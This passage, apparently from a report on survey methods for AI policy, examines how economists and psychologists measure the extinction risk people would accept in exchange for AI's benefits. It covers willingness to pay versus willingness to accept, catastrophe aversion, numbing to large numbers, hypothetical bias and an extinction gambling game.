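This supports Hanemann, because the gap disappeared for something the students could easily replace and mostly persisted for their health. But when Shogren and colleagues auctioned mugs, the gap disappeared after a few rounds, whereas Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler had found that it stayed about the same over four or five rounds.

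Other economists suspect that people misunderstand the task. Someone used to haggling may ask for more than their true minimum out of habit. Plott and Zeiler (2005), in *The Willingness to Pay/Willingness to Accept Gap, the "Endowment Effect," Subject Misconceptions*, gave people thorough training, practice and anonymity before asking them to value mugs, and found no significant gap. Isoni, Loomes and Sugden, in a reassessment with the same title, confirmed the result for mugs but found a persistent gap for lotteries under the same procedures. Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, couldn't reproduce the result for mugs, and found a gap even among people who had made no obvious mistakes in the practice rounds.

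Misunderstanding probably explains some of the most extreme first answers, such as the demands for thousands of dollars to eat an ordinary meal, but it is less likely to explain a gap that remains after 20 rounds. Loss aversion has problems as an explanation too. *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion* (Chapman et al., 2023) surveyed 4,000 American adults, who made choices about lotteries for real money. The size of a person's gap had little to do with how loss-averse they were in other gambles. WTA and WTP were also weakly correlated at best, so researchers can't estimate what someone would demand by multiplying what they would pay by seven.

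### When no payment is enough

In a 1980 paper (reprinted in Howard and Matheson, *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, 1984), the decision analyst Ronald Howard imagined a "black pill" that kills painlessly with some probability. He asked whether a person should take it for a given payment, such as $1,000 for a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, which implies a VSL of $10 million. But the payment a person needs doesn't keep rising in proportion to the risk.

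Jones's utility function with γ = 2 shows why. A year at consumption c scores 7 − 1/c, or 6 at today's average, and death scores 0. Suppose someone's consumption would stay at that average for the rest of their life, and they face a single immediate risk of death, p. They would give up a share w of their consumption every year to remove this risk if

7 − 1/(1 − w) = (1 − p) × 6

which gives w = 6p / (1 + 6p). This is their WTP. If they don't already face the risk, they would need their consumption to rise by a share x such that

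(1 − p) × [7 − 1/(1 + x)] = 6

which gives x = 6p / (1 − 7p). This is their WTA.

At a 1% risk, the person would pay 5.7% of their consumption to avoid the risk or demand an extra 6.5% to bear it. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year and has 40 years left, these amounts total about $91,000 and $103,000, close to the $100,000 implied by a value of a statistical life of $10 million. At a 10% risk, the person would pay 37.5% but demand an extra 200%, which would triple their consumption.

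The denominator of x reaches zero when the risk is 1/7, or about 14%. This is the person's p* for unlimited wealth, so no payment is enough to make them accept a higher risk. But the same person would give up at most six-sevenths of their consumption even to avoid certain death, because life on the remaining seventh scores zero, the same as death.

With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), there is no ceiling, so some payment is always enough. The table compares the two cases and gives every payment as a share of yearly consumption.

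| Risk of death | WTP if γ = 2 | WTA if γ = 2 | WTP if γ = 1 | WTA if γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.7% | 6.5% | 5.8% | 6.2% |
| 5% | 23% | 46% | 26% | 37% |
| 10% | 37.5% | 200% | 45% | 95% |
| 20% | 55% | No payment is enough | 70% | 348% |
| 50% | 75% | No payment is enough | 95% | About 40,000% |

These figures come from a one-off comparison with constant income, so they differ from those of models with economic growth. In one such model, Jones found a p* of only 7% for unlimited wealth with γ = 2.

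The calculation explains a large gap only for large risks. At a risk of 0.1%, WTA should be about 1% higher than WTP. But Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler cite a 1980 study by Thaler in which people demanded 10 to 100 times as much to accept a 0.1% risk of sudden death as they would pay to remove an existing risk of the same size. The shape of this utility function can't explain that gap, though loss aversion or misunderstanding may.

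The philosopher John Broome points out in *How to value a person's life* that in expected utility theory, the badness of a risk of death is proportional to its probability. A 15% risk is therefore not infinitely bad, even though no payment makes up for it. A 10% risk is ten times as bad as a 1% risk, but with γ = 2, WTA is 31 times as high and WTP is less than seven times as high. Linnerooth (1982) argues in *Murdering Statistical Lives* that the problem arises because money is of no use to people who die unless they care about what they leave behind. She accepts payments as a measure of small risks but not of large ones. This is a reason to ask people directly for a probability if their p* might be 10% or more.

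### What people are entitled to

People who think AI companies are imposing a danger on everyone will favour WTA. Howard argued that nobody should impose a large risk on another person without their consent. He proposed that courts forbid anyone from doing so unless they had insurance to pay for the deaths they might cause. Insurance can't work for extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or claim. AI companies would therefore have to compensate people in advance, and only WTA measures how much that would take.

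People who see AI progress as the default will favour measuring willingness to pay. They can argue that nobody has a right to stop every new technology that carries some danger, and that those who want more safety should be willing to give something up for it. A seriously ill person might go further and claim a right to the medicine AI could bring. On that view, the survey should ask how much compensation they would need to accept a pause in AI development.

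WTP also has a practical advantage, because people can't offer more than they have, whereas many people asked for their WTA refuse to name any amount. The NOAA panel preferred WTP for oil spills, where the lower figure was a cautious estimate of what a polluter owed. For AI, using the lower figure is less cautious, because it puts a lower monetary value on the danger and so raises the estimate of p*. Horowitz and McConnell mention a similar complaint about environmental policy, where analysts often use WTP even though people stand to lose something they already have.

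Telling people that they can refuse might narrow the gap. In four experiments on where to put facilities such as nuclear waste sites, Horowitz and McConnell found an average ratio of 4.1, below the average of 10 for public goods. They suggested that residents may have felt they already controlled the decision. Four experiments are too few to establish that a sense of control narrows the gap, but a survey could test this by telling half the respondents that AI will go ahead only if most people vote for it.

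AI would compensate people mainly through new medicine and cheaper goods, not cash. Benefits in kind can justify risks that money can't. If AI doubled the remaining life of the person in the calculation without making them richer, they would accept a risk of up to 50%, provided they didn't discount the future. People may also find such benefits easier to accept than money, because a cure for cancer seems less like a bribe. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler suggest that some people demand huge sums for the loss of a public good because taking the money seems illegitimate.

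But a benefit compensates someone only if they want it and receive it. A truck driver who loses his job to AI and never needs the new medicine might get very little. A survey should also exclude cures that researchers would have found just as soon without AI.

If researchers fix the benefits in a survey and ask for p*, a consistent person's answer shouldn't depend on who holds the right. Suppose AI would make someone 25% richer for life (an invented figure). With γ = 2, that future scores 6.2, life without AI scores 6, and p* is 0.2 / 6.2, or 3.2%. The researchers could tell respondents either that AI will not go ahead unless people agree to the risk, or that it will go ahead unless people give up the extra income. Both versions compare the same two futures, so p* should be 3.2% either way.

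Loss aversion predicts different answers. If losses count twice as much as gains, someone who starts without AI would accept a risk of at most 1.6%, because the catastrophe is a loss and the extra income is a gain. Someone who already expects the income would keep it at any risk up to about 6.3%, because giving it up is now the loss. Researchers could randomly assign people to the two versions and compare their answers. A gap would mean the public's p* depends partly on whether people already see AI's benefits as theirs.

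## Whether people judge extinction by the number of deaths

Economists who multiply a value of a statistical life (VSL) by the number of people at risk treat extinction as about eight billion separate deaths, and Jones's model makes a similar assumption. Such calculations give the right p* only for people who see extinction that way. People will accept less risk than the calculated p* if they think the end of humanity would be a further loss on top of the deaths, and more if eight billion deaths feel little worse to them than a million.

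### The last fifth of humanity

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because extinction would also destroy humanity's future. He expected most people to disagree.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested his prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the share of people killed from 99% to 80%, to make it easier to believe that the survivors could recover. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of people and one that kills everyone. More than four-fifths ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked these people which step was worse, from nobody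 to 80% or from 80% to everyone. Only 23% in Britain (50 of 213) and 19% in the United States (27 of 144) chose the second.

Other participants read different versions of the question.

| Version | Chose the last step, Britain | Chose the last step, United States |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| It kills zebras instead | 44% | 35% |
| It leaves people unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
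| It kills people, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, but any survivors' descendants reach a utopia | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues concluded that people concentrate on the victims and forget what comes afterwards. When the victims are zebras, people find it easier to think about the species. In another version, sterilisation ends humanity without killing anyone, but answers in the American sample did not differ significantly from those to the first version, in which people are killed. People who did better on a test of careful thinking were more likely to choose the last step, from near-extinction to extinction, as the worse one, so some of the others might change their minds if they had more time.

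The reminder about the long term also told people that humanity could recover if a fifth of it survived. Someone who doubted this in the first version would have seen little difference between losing 80% and losing everyone, even if they cared a lot about the future. So some of those who chose the first step may have cared about extinction but doubted that the survivors could recover.

The question can also miss people who think extinction is somewhat worse than the deaths it involves. Suppose the badness of deaths rises in proportion to their number, and killing everyone scores 100 points for the deaths alone. The first step, in which 80% of people die, then scores 80 points, and the last step, in which the remaining 20% die, scores 20 plus whatever the person adds for the end of humanity. They will call the last step worse only if they add more than 60 points. So people who chose the first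 step may still think that extinction is up to 60% worse than the deaths alone.

An error of that size changes p* only modestly. The person in the earlier invented example scores the catastrophe at 0, life without AI at 80 and the good AI future at 100. If these scores count only the deaths, their p* is 20%. If they add 60% to the loss, the catastrophe scores −48 and p* falls to 20/148, or 13.5%. But the people who choose the last step might add any amount. If the end of humanity adds ten times the loss from the deaths, the catastrophe scores −800 and p* is 2.2%. Counting deaths may therefore work fairly well for most people who haven't thought about the long term, and very badly for a minority.

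People who work on the problem mostly belong to that minority. Schubert and colleagues used a newsletter of the effective altruism movement and similar groups to recruit 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Of the 28 who read the first version and gave the expected ranking, 24 (86%) chose the last step, compared with 37% of Oxford students. The small forum poll with a median acceptable risk of 1% drew on the same movement, so its median could be much lower than the public's even if both groups want the benefits of AI equally.

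### When the survey promises a splendid future

In the utopia version, humanity has a very long future "better than today in every conceivable way", with no war, crime or sadness. Surveys about AI often describe its benefits in similar terms. The informal web vote, for example, offered a world without disease in which everyone is richer than the richest person today. These descriptions are meant to make success seem more valuable, but they can also make extinction seem worse, because people see what it would destroy.

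Suppose a glowing description raises the invented person's score for the good AI future from 100 to 150. If nothing else changed, p* would rise from 20% to 70/150, or 47%. But if the description also makes the person think of all the generations who would never live, they might lower their score for the catastrophe from 0 to −200. Then p* is 70/350, which is 20% again. A researcher who saw no change in p* might conclude that the person doesn't care about the benefits, when two large effects have cancelled out.

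The person may also believe that humanity would reach the same utopia without AI, only later. If that belief raises the value of life without AI from 80 to 130, p* falls to 20/350, or 5.7%. A promise of utopia can therefore make people more cautious than a promise of modest improvements. Researchers who describe a utopia in a survey should specify whether it can be reached only with AI.

People who expect a better future tend to regard extinction as worse, even when nobody has described that future to them. Schubert and colleagues found a correlation of 0.51 between the two in an American sample of 183 people. Researchers could separate the effects by telling half the sample that the benefits are longer and richer lives for people alive today, and the other half that they are a better world for every later generation. Before and after reading about the benefits, both halves could also rate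 how bad extinction would be.

### One large accident or many small ones

Apart from the loss of the future, people might dislike so many deaths happening at once. Suppose the US President and Vice President are flying to the same ceremony, and each plane has a 1% chance of crashing. If they share a plane, there is a 1% chance that both die. If they fly separately, there is about a 2% chance that one of them dies and a 1-in-10,000 chance that both do. The expected number of deaths is the same. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) uses this example to define catastrophe aversion as a preference for the option with the less spread-out range of possible death tolls when the expected number of deaths is equal, which here means flying separately.

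Governments have good reasons to keep the two leaders apart, but a family might prefer to fly together. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four choosing among four planes, one of which is defective. If each takes a different plane, one of them will certainly die and the other three will grieve. If they share a plane, there is a three-in-four chance that nobody dies and a one-in-four chance that they all die, leaving none of them to grieve.

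Most surveys suggest the public is not averse to catastrophes in this sense. Of the 19 results the review lists, 13 show the opposite preference, three show catastrophe aversion and three show neither. In one of the studies, Slovic and colleagues asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce accidents that kill one person or accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents, even though reducing the large accidents would have cut the expected number of deaths by 10%.

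After a fire at King's Cross station killed 31 people in 1987, London Underground wanted to know whether to spend more per life on preventing disasters than on preventing smaller accidents. *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety* (Jones-Lee and Loomes, 1995) found no support for this among passengers. According to *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* (Jones-Lee and Spackman, 2013), two-thirds of the 222 people in the focus groups disagreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single Underground accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, and a fifth agreed. Given a choice between two safety schemes that would prevent equally many deaths, 46% preferred the one aimed at small accidents, 23% the one aimed at large accidents, and 31% thought them equally good.

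The researchers also asked how many deaths one scheme would have to prevent to be as good as the other. They first calculated that preventing a death in a large accident was worth 0.98 times as much as preventing one in a small accident. They later decided that a simple average gave too much weight to extreme answers, and a better method gave 0.79. Larger British surveys in 2006 found a slight preference for preventing deaths in large accidents, with ratios of 1.18 for a major train collision and 1.11 for a fire in a tunnel. None of these figures is far from one, so counting deaths is a reasonable approximation for accidents of this size.

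The reasons people gave make the result harder to apply to AI. Some Underground passengers doubted that money could prevent large accidents, because each has its own unpredictable cause. In another study, by Rheinberger, people held planners responsible for repeated small accidents but excused rare large ones as random events. Few people would regard an AI catastrophe as a random event, because companies would have built the technology despite warnings.

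Fairness explains some of the other results. In another study from the review, Keller and Sarin described 100 islanders threatened by a disease, with only a limited supply of serum. Sharing the serum equally would leave each islander with a 10% chance of dying. Giving it all to half of them would leave that half with a 5% chance and the rest with a 15% chance. All but one of 53 people chose equal shares. Equal shares make very high and very low death tolls slightly more likely, so this choice counts as evidence against catastrophe aversion, but people were probably trying not to abandon anyone.

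One of the three studies that found catastrophe aversion was about nuclear accidents, and its participants paid attention to the number of deaths and not to the probability. The participants in another were 22 senior French officials responsible for public safety. AI is more like nuclear power than road traffic, because people have little control over it and fear a disaster they have never experienced. If the public reacts to AI as people in the first study did to nuclear accidents, it will accept less risk than the Underground study suggests.

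### Numbing to large numbers

The Nobel laureate Albert Szent-Györgyi said he would risk his life for one suffering man, yet could discuss the destruction of whole cities without feeling much, because he was "unable to multiply one man's suffering by a hundred million". Psychologists call this psychophysical numbing. Just as a candle makes a big difference in a dark room but hardly any in a bright one, each additional death may add less to people's distress. Psychophysical numbing resembles the scope insensitivity found in surveys about payments, but it concerns how people value lives even when no money is involved.

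Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, asked 54 students to compare aid programmes for Rwandan refugees. Two of the programmes would each save 4,500 people by providing clean water, one in a camp of 11,000 and the other in a camp of 250,000. When asked directly where it was better to save the lives, 44% chose the smaller camp, 14% chose the larger, and 42% had no preference. People seemed to care about the share of the camp they could save as well as the number of lives.

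In *Numbing or sensitization?*, Ziano, Xiao and colleagues tried to repeat this experiment. According to FORRT's online record of replications, *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, their three attempts to replicate the first study failed and found the opposite effect, though the record describes the whole project's results as mixed. So we shouldn't assume that people always value a life less when more people are in danger.

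Researchers have also measured numbing by asking people how large different death tolls seem. In one experiment cited by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues, the perceived size of a war rose with the number of deaths to the power of 0.32, so a war had to kill almost nine times as many people to seem twice as large. When the researchers expressed the same losses as deaths per day, the exponent rose to 0.99, and the numbing practically disappeared. People's reaction to "eight billion deaths" may therefore depend on how the interviewer expresses the number.

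An invented example shows what numbing and catastrophe aversion would each do to p*. Suppose AI would prevent every death in the next decade, during which about 7% of the world's population would otherwise die, but carries a risk p of killing everyone at the start. If the badness of N deaths is N^a, and N is the whole population, the gamble breaks even when

p × N^a = (0.07 × N)^a

so p = 0.07^a. The population cancels out, and only the exponent matters.

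| Exponent (a) | Where the exponent comes from | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Invented, to represent catastrophe aversion | 1.9% |
| 1 | Every death counts equally | 7% |
| 0.84 | Rheinberger's study of choices about road accidents | 11% |
| 0.32 | The perceived size of wars | 43% |

The range is wide, but the last row is the least reliable because people can see a war as only twice as large and still think it is more than twice as bad. Rheinberger's exponent is more relevant because it comes from choices between safety policies, but those policies involved a few road deaths a year. Most studies in the review concerned fewer than 1,000 deaths, and none involved human extinction. The formula also leaves out future generations, so it describes someone who cares only about deaths.

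Numbing may also explain part of what Schubert and colleagues found. If only the deaths count, someone with an exponent of 0.32 would see killing 80% of humanity as already 93% as bad as killing everyone. They would judge the step from 80% to everyone worse than the step from no deaths to 80% only if the end of humanity added at least 86% to the badness of the deaths. Without numbing, 60% would be enough. A person can therefore care a lot about humanity's future and still judge the first step worse.

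### How likely extinction has to be to come first

People who multiplied the probability of extinction by the number of deaths would consider even a small risk extremely important. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) tested whether people think this way. Their paper, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, is the journal version of the five studies with 2,147 people mentioned earlier. The median American put the chance of human extinction within the next 100 years at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15% for this century. But when the researchers asked how high the chance would have to be for preventing extinction to become "the very highest priority of governments and society in general", the median answers were 30% in the US and 40% in China. In two later American experiments, people who received no special instructions gave medians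 of 20% and 22%.

The 30% figure does not measure how much risk people would accept, because the question offers no benefit in exchange for the danger. Also, as noted earlier, people can put other problems first and still refuse to add to the risk. Their answers also depend on whether they think governments could do anything useful, and the question covers extinction from every cause.

The same participants clearly did not accept the 5% risk of extinction they believed they faced, let alone a 30% risk. The median American thought the world spent 2% of its income on reducing the risk of extinction and that it should spend 11%.

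Even as a measure of priorities, the 30% figure seems unreliable. Coleman and colleagues asked the same Americans whether reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority, and 63% agreed. Yet 71% had said that extinction would need to be more likely than they thought it was to deserve that priority, so at least a third of the sample must have given conflicting answers. Another group of Americans ranked eight issues and put extinction sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

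An experiment asked 1,000 Americans how likely a risk of human extinction would have to be to become the top priority. Half of them first answered the same question about a risk that could kill everyone in a city of one million, which reduced the median for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. That is a large effect for one extra question, but much smaller than counting deaths would imply. The world has about 8,000 times as many people as the city, so someone who counted deaths and would put the city first at a 10% risk should put humanity first at about 0.001%. People who think in proportions might see less difference between the two risks, because one could kill everyone in the city and the other everyone in the world.

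The lower threshold didn't change what people wanted governments to do. On a scale from −3 (strongly favour current issues such as health care) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction), the average was 0.54 without the city question and 0.64 with it, not a significant difference. In another experiment, 15 minutes of training in multiplying probabilities by consequences reduced the median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%, but also left priorities unchanged.

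People's priorities differed too much between two similar surveys to support Coleman and colleagues' suggestion that these priorities may be relatively fixed. Untrained people averaged −0.68 in the second experiment, more than a full point lower than in the first, although the scale and the competing issues were the same. Everyone in the first experiment had just read about a risk that would kill the entire population, whereas people in the second had just estimated how likely extinction was. The samples may also have differed.

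Only about two-thirds of the American participants said that extinction within 100 years would be bad, while about a quarter said it would be neither good nor bad and around 7% said it would be good. If the last two groups meant this literally, almost a third of the sample would lose nothing in a catastrophe and should accept any risk for any benefit. More likely, many were judging humanity from a distance, perhaps from the point of view of other species, and would answer differently about a catastrophe that killed them and their families next year. Researchers who find a p* close to 100% should ask those respondents what they think they would lose.

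### More than one way to go extinct

Extinction also differs from a collection of ordinary deaths because it can happen only once. A road safety programme saves lives whether or not a cancer programme succeeds, but preventing a deadly pandemic achieves little if nuclear war kills everyone anyway. If the dangers are independent, humanity's chance of surviving them all is the product of its chances of surviving each.

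*People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) gives an example in which humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one danger and a 40% chance of surviving another, so its chance of surviving both is 0.04 × 0.40 = 1.6%. One project would raise the 4% to 9%, and another would raise the 40% to 80%. The first project would help more, although the second looks far better. The chance of surviving both dangers would rise to 0.09 × 0.40 = 3.6% with the first project and 0.04 × 0.80 = 3.2% with the second, because the first more than doubles one of the two chances and the second only doubles the other.

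The next dollar should therefore go to the danger where it raises the chance of survival by the largest proportion. This is the danger with the lowest ratio of the chance of survival to the improvement in that chance per dollar. It should receive money first, until its ratio rises to match the next lowest.

The researchers asked Americans to play the director of an organisation that had $100 million to divide among three such dangers. Each person solved six problems drawn from a set of 120, and the study analysed the 2,072 people who finished and passed an attention check. They sensibly gave more to dangers that money could reduce easily, but they divided the money too evenly and gave too little to dangers that humanity was unlikely to survive.

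Elga and colleagues also described the problem as increasing survival instead of reducing disaster, but people made the same mistakes. In a third version, they told people the factor by which the full budget would multiply the chance of surviving each danger, which is almost the answer. That didn't help either, and 59% of the people who saw this version failed the attention check, compared with about a third in the other versions. The researchers suggested showing people complete budgets, each labelled with humanity's overall chance of survival, so they wouldn't have to combine the risks themselves.

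A survey about AI could ask people to make the same kind of calculation, because AI might reduce other dangers while adding its own. Suppose AI would raise humanity's chance of surviving everything else from 40% to 50% (invented figures). If people care only about survival, they should accept a risk from AI of up to 1 − 40/50, or 20%. If AI would instead raise the chance from 80% to 90%, the limit is 1 − 80/90, or about 11%. Both improvements are ten percentage points, so people who ignore how bad the other dangers are might give the same p* for both.

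The mistake of adding up the risks hardly matters when every risk is small. Raising the chance of surviving other dangers from 98% to 99% justifies an AI risk of 1.0%, and raising it from 90% to 91% justifies 1.1%. The median American expects a 5% chance of extinction, and for people with that view, adding gives nearly the right answer. Many of the problems Elga and colleagues used were much bleaker, because they drew the survival chances at random from between 1% and 99%. For someone who thinks humanity will probably destroy itself without AI, the other dangers have a large effect on p*, and a survey would have to show the overall chance of survival with and without AI.

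## Whether people would answer the same way if it counted

People who answer a survey about AI don't have to pay the tax they vote for or run the risk they accept. Economists use the term "hypothetical bias" for the difference between what people say they would do and what they do when the choice is real. They usually measure it by asking one group what they would pay for something and asking another group, or the same people later, to pay real money for it.

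Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, collected 83 comparisons from 28 studies of what people said they would pay and what they actually paid. The mean ratio of stated to actual payment was 2.6, but the median was only 1.35. The mean was raised by the ten highest ratios, which averaged 10.3, while the other 73 averaged 1.54. Murphy and colleagues could not find what the extreme cases had in common.

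Later reviews put the average ratio of stated to actual spending at about two. Penn and Hu (2018) analysed 131 studies in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, and *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (Crane, 2018) reports that stated spending was almost double actual spending. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which covers 87 studies, also found a factor of two.

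The bias grows with the amount people say they would pay. On the curve that Murphy and colleagues fitted, someone who says $7 actually pays about $4, and someone who says $27 pays about $10. By the same curve, the invented household that offered $200 a year for AI safety would pay about $62, though most of the studies involved much smaller sums.

If people exaggerate what they would pay for safety, they tolerate more risk than their answers suggest. For example, if a household's stated payments imply a p* of 5% (an invented figure) but it would really pay only half as much, its actual p* is 10%.

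Answers to a direct question about p* could be biased in either direction. One person might answer 0% because they won't actually lose the benefits of AI by refusing them in a survey, while another might accept 20% because nobody will die as a result. The studies of payments don't show which is more common.

### Warnings and certainty questions

Researchers can reduce the bias by warning respondents that people often overstate what they would pay and asking them not to, or by stressing that the answers matter. They can also ask people who say yes how certain they are, and count the uncertain ones as no. Crane reports that warnings reduced the gap between stated and real spending by 41%, stressing that the answers matter by 95%, and certainty questions by 99%. Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, found that warnings work better for public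 goods, which include AI safety, and when the interviewer also reminds people of their budget.

Researchers can also correct the answers afterwards, which is called calibration. For example, they might run a small experiment with real money, find that people paid half of what they had said, and halve the answers in a larger survey. Loomis (2014), in *Strategies for Overcoming Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Surveys*, notes that counting a "yes" only when the person is certain enough of it can bring stated payments down to match actual cash contributions. But researchers need to know the actual contributions to decide how certain is enough, and they have no equivalent data for an AI catastrophe.

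Researchers also don't know which answers to correct in a question about p*. In the earlier invented poll, 45% of people accepted a 5% risk of extinction. Suppose a third of those who said yes and a third of those who said no were unsure. Support falls to 30% if researchers count every unsure yes as a no, and rises to 63% if they count every unsure no as a yes. Researchers usually make the first correction when the question is about a payment, because they know that people tend to overstate what they would pay, but they have no such evidence about gambles with extinction.

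Remedies can distort the answers of people who were already taking the survey seriously. Chopra and Vossler (2024), in *Are we doing more harm than good?*, tested three of them with both hypothetical and real payments. An oath of honesty lowered hypothetical payments but raised real ones by more than 30%. Adjusting for how certain people were of their answers greatly reduced both, so it would have made truthful answers too low. Chopra and Vossler recommend first finding out which respondents think the survey is hypothetical, and using the remedies only on them.

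### When it pays to tell the truth

The economists Richard Carson and Theodore Groves think the idea of hypothetical bias is confused. In a 2007 paper, they divided survey questions into two kinds. A question is consequential if respondents think their answers might influence a decision they care about. Otherwise it is inconsequential, and because every answer is equally good for the respondents, economic theory makes no prediction about what they will say.

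In *Incentive and information properties of preference questions* (2011), Carson and Groves argue that most experiments on hypothetical bias asked questions whose answers wouldn't affect any decision, and so reveal little about surveys that governments might act on. They also object to comparing surveys with donations. Someone who wants a charity to protect a forest has a reason to say they would donate, since this encourages the charity to start, but once it does, they have a reason to let others pay. Their survey answer therefore overstates what the forest is worth to them, and their donation understates it. Carson and Groves point out that polls taken shortly before referendums predict the results very well.

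In *Truth in Consequentiality*, Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012) derive four theoretical conditions that together make a truthful answer the respondent's best choice. Respondents must care about the outcome. The authorities must be able to make everyone pay. The question must be a yes-or-no vote on a single proposal. Finally, a yes vote must sometimes raise, and never lower, the chance that the proposal goes ahead.

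The proof is short. Suppose the vote is on whether to go ahead with AI at a known risk. Compared with voting no, voting yes changes a person's expected utility by

(increase in the chance of going ahead) × (value of going ahead − value of not going ahead)

The first term is never negative, so people do best to vote yes if they prefer going ahead and no if they don't, whatever they expect others to do. The person in the earlier invented example scores life without AI at 80 and a gamble with a 5% risk of catastrophe at 95. If their vote raises the chance of going ahead by one in a million, a truthful yes gains them 15 millionths of a point, a tiny amount that they would miss out on by lying. If they are certain that their vote can't matter, they lose nothing by lying or clicking at random.

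Asking for the highest acceptable risk doesn't meet the third condition. Someone with a p* of 2% who expects officials to average the answers and get 10% should answer 0% to pull the average down. People may also answer strategically when a poll has several options. Someone who wants AI companies to stop might choose "slow down" if they think stopping has no chance. A yes-or-no vote avoids both problems.

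### Paying for trees in Quebec

Vossler and colleagues tested the theory with 220 people in Quebec City in 2009. Each voted on 12 proposals to plant rows of trees on farmland, at a personal cost of C$10 to C$75. Three groups voted with real money. In one of them, the researchers rolled a die to choose a proposal and then rolled two more to get a number from 0 to 99. If the percentage of yes votes was at least that high, everyone in the session paid and the researchers had the trees planted. The fourth group, of 55 people, only took a survey, but the researchers told them a government agency would receive the results.

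For three rows of trees along 600 metres of road, people in the first group would pay C$45.05 on average, while those in the survey group said they would pay C$59.63, or 32% more. Vossler and colleagues also asked how much people thought the authorities would consider their choices. The answers of the 30 people in the survey group who expected more than a weak influence did not differ significantly from those of the groups that paid.

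*Consequentiality* (Carson, Groves and List, 2014) also reports a field experiment in which people voted on a public good, and the results fit the theory. But 30 people are too few to rule out a modest bias. Vossler and colleagues also did not randomly assign who would believe the survey had influence, and people who trust the government to listen may differ in other ways from people who don't.

The three paying groups gave similar answers even though one of them did not know how the researchers would use the votes. This is encouraging for surveys about AI, because nobody can tell respondents exactly how a poll will affect a law. Respondents also seemed to do little strategic thinking. Only one of the 55 people in the survey group said that guessing how others would vote had changed any of their own votes.

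### A survey about a bill in Congress

Bills to pause or license advanced AI are before the US Congress, so a survey could ask about a decision that politicians may really make. The researchers could arrange to send the results to members of Congress and tell respondents that they will. Most people care about the outcome, and nobody could avoid the downsides of a pause. If it delayed a cancer drug, everyone would have to wait for it, including people who had said they wouldn't mind.

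The other two conditions are harder to meet. The bill by Sanders and Casar combines a pause with a ban on superintelligence, and Congress could amend it. Someone who wants a milder law might support the bill as a first step or oppose it in the hope of a better one. Many people may also doubt that their answers would have any influence. In Quebec, 25 of the 55 people in the survey group expected their answers to have a weak influence or less, even on planting trees. AI is now hotly debated, and Vossler and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to such topics, on which people have entrenched political views or distrust policymakers' motives.

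A real bill also makes p* harder to measure, because it doesn't come with a stated probability of catastrophe. An interviewer can ask people to suppose that the risk is 5%, but people who think it is 20% and expect Congress to see the results have a reason to vote as if it were 20%. That reason gets stronger the more they believe their answers will affect the law.

Researchers could measure how much consequences affect people's answers by telling only a random half of respondents that Congress will receive the results. If the two halves answered similarly, and the first half believed what they were told, there would be less reason to worry about hypothetical bias. A state referendum on an AI law would be a better test, because researchers could compare the vote with polls taken just before it.

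### A game with a mushroom cloud

Nobody can test what people would do if their answer really exposed humanity to extinction. Maier, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing the Extinction Gambling Task*, instead created a game in which "extinction" ends a player's earnings. They analysed 157 people who passed attention and comprehension checks. After 20 practice rounds, each person made 100 choices for real money. The safe option had a 50% chance of paying 1p. The risky option had a 47.5% chance of paying 10p, a 47.5% chance of paying nothing and a 5% chance of extinction. After extinction, the piggy bank on the screen turned into a mushroom cloud, and the player had to finish the remaining rounds without earning anything more.

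In one version, which 90 people played, extinction ended all future earnings but players kept what they had already won. A risky choice pays 4.75p on average and a safe one pays 0.5p, so the risky choice gains 4.25p but carries a 5% chance of losing everything still to come. To earn as much as possible on average, players should take the risk only when their expected future earnings are below

4.25p / 0.05 = 85p

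At the start, future earnings are worth more than that, so the best plan is to play safe for 56 rounds and then take the risk in each of the last 44. Jones reasons the same way when he compares the growth from another year of AI with the value of the life it puts at risk.

Only about 10% of people who followed the best plan would survive to the end, but 23% of the players did, so they took too little risk overall. They also took some risks too early. At round 50, when the best plan is still to play safe, an estimated 47% of choices were risky.

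For the other 67 people, extinction also wiped out everything they had already won. Their best strategy was to take risks early, when they had little to lose, and become more careful as their winnings grew. Finding the exact plan takes a computer, yet these players came close to it. At round 50, only 10% of their choices were risky. 57% survived, compared with 67% under the best plan, and this difference could easily be due to chance.

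The players therefore understood that extinction is worse when it destroys the past as well as the future, and changed their behaviour accordingly. This is some evidence that people can think sensibly about an event that ends everything. But everyone faced the same 5% risk, so the game doesn't test whether people neglect probability.

The game also can't measure anyone's p*. The best plan in the first version earns about £1.13 on average, and players who went extinct still received $1.50 for taking part. Someone could accept a 5% chance of losing a few pennies but refuse a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. The players also gambled only with their own money, and they could practise. Maier and colleagues note that people who learn about rare events from experience tend to underestimate them, and that nobody has experienced human extinction.

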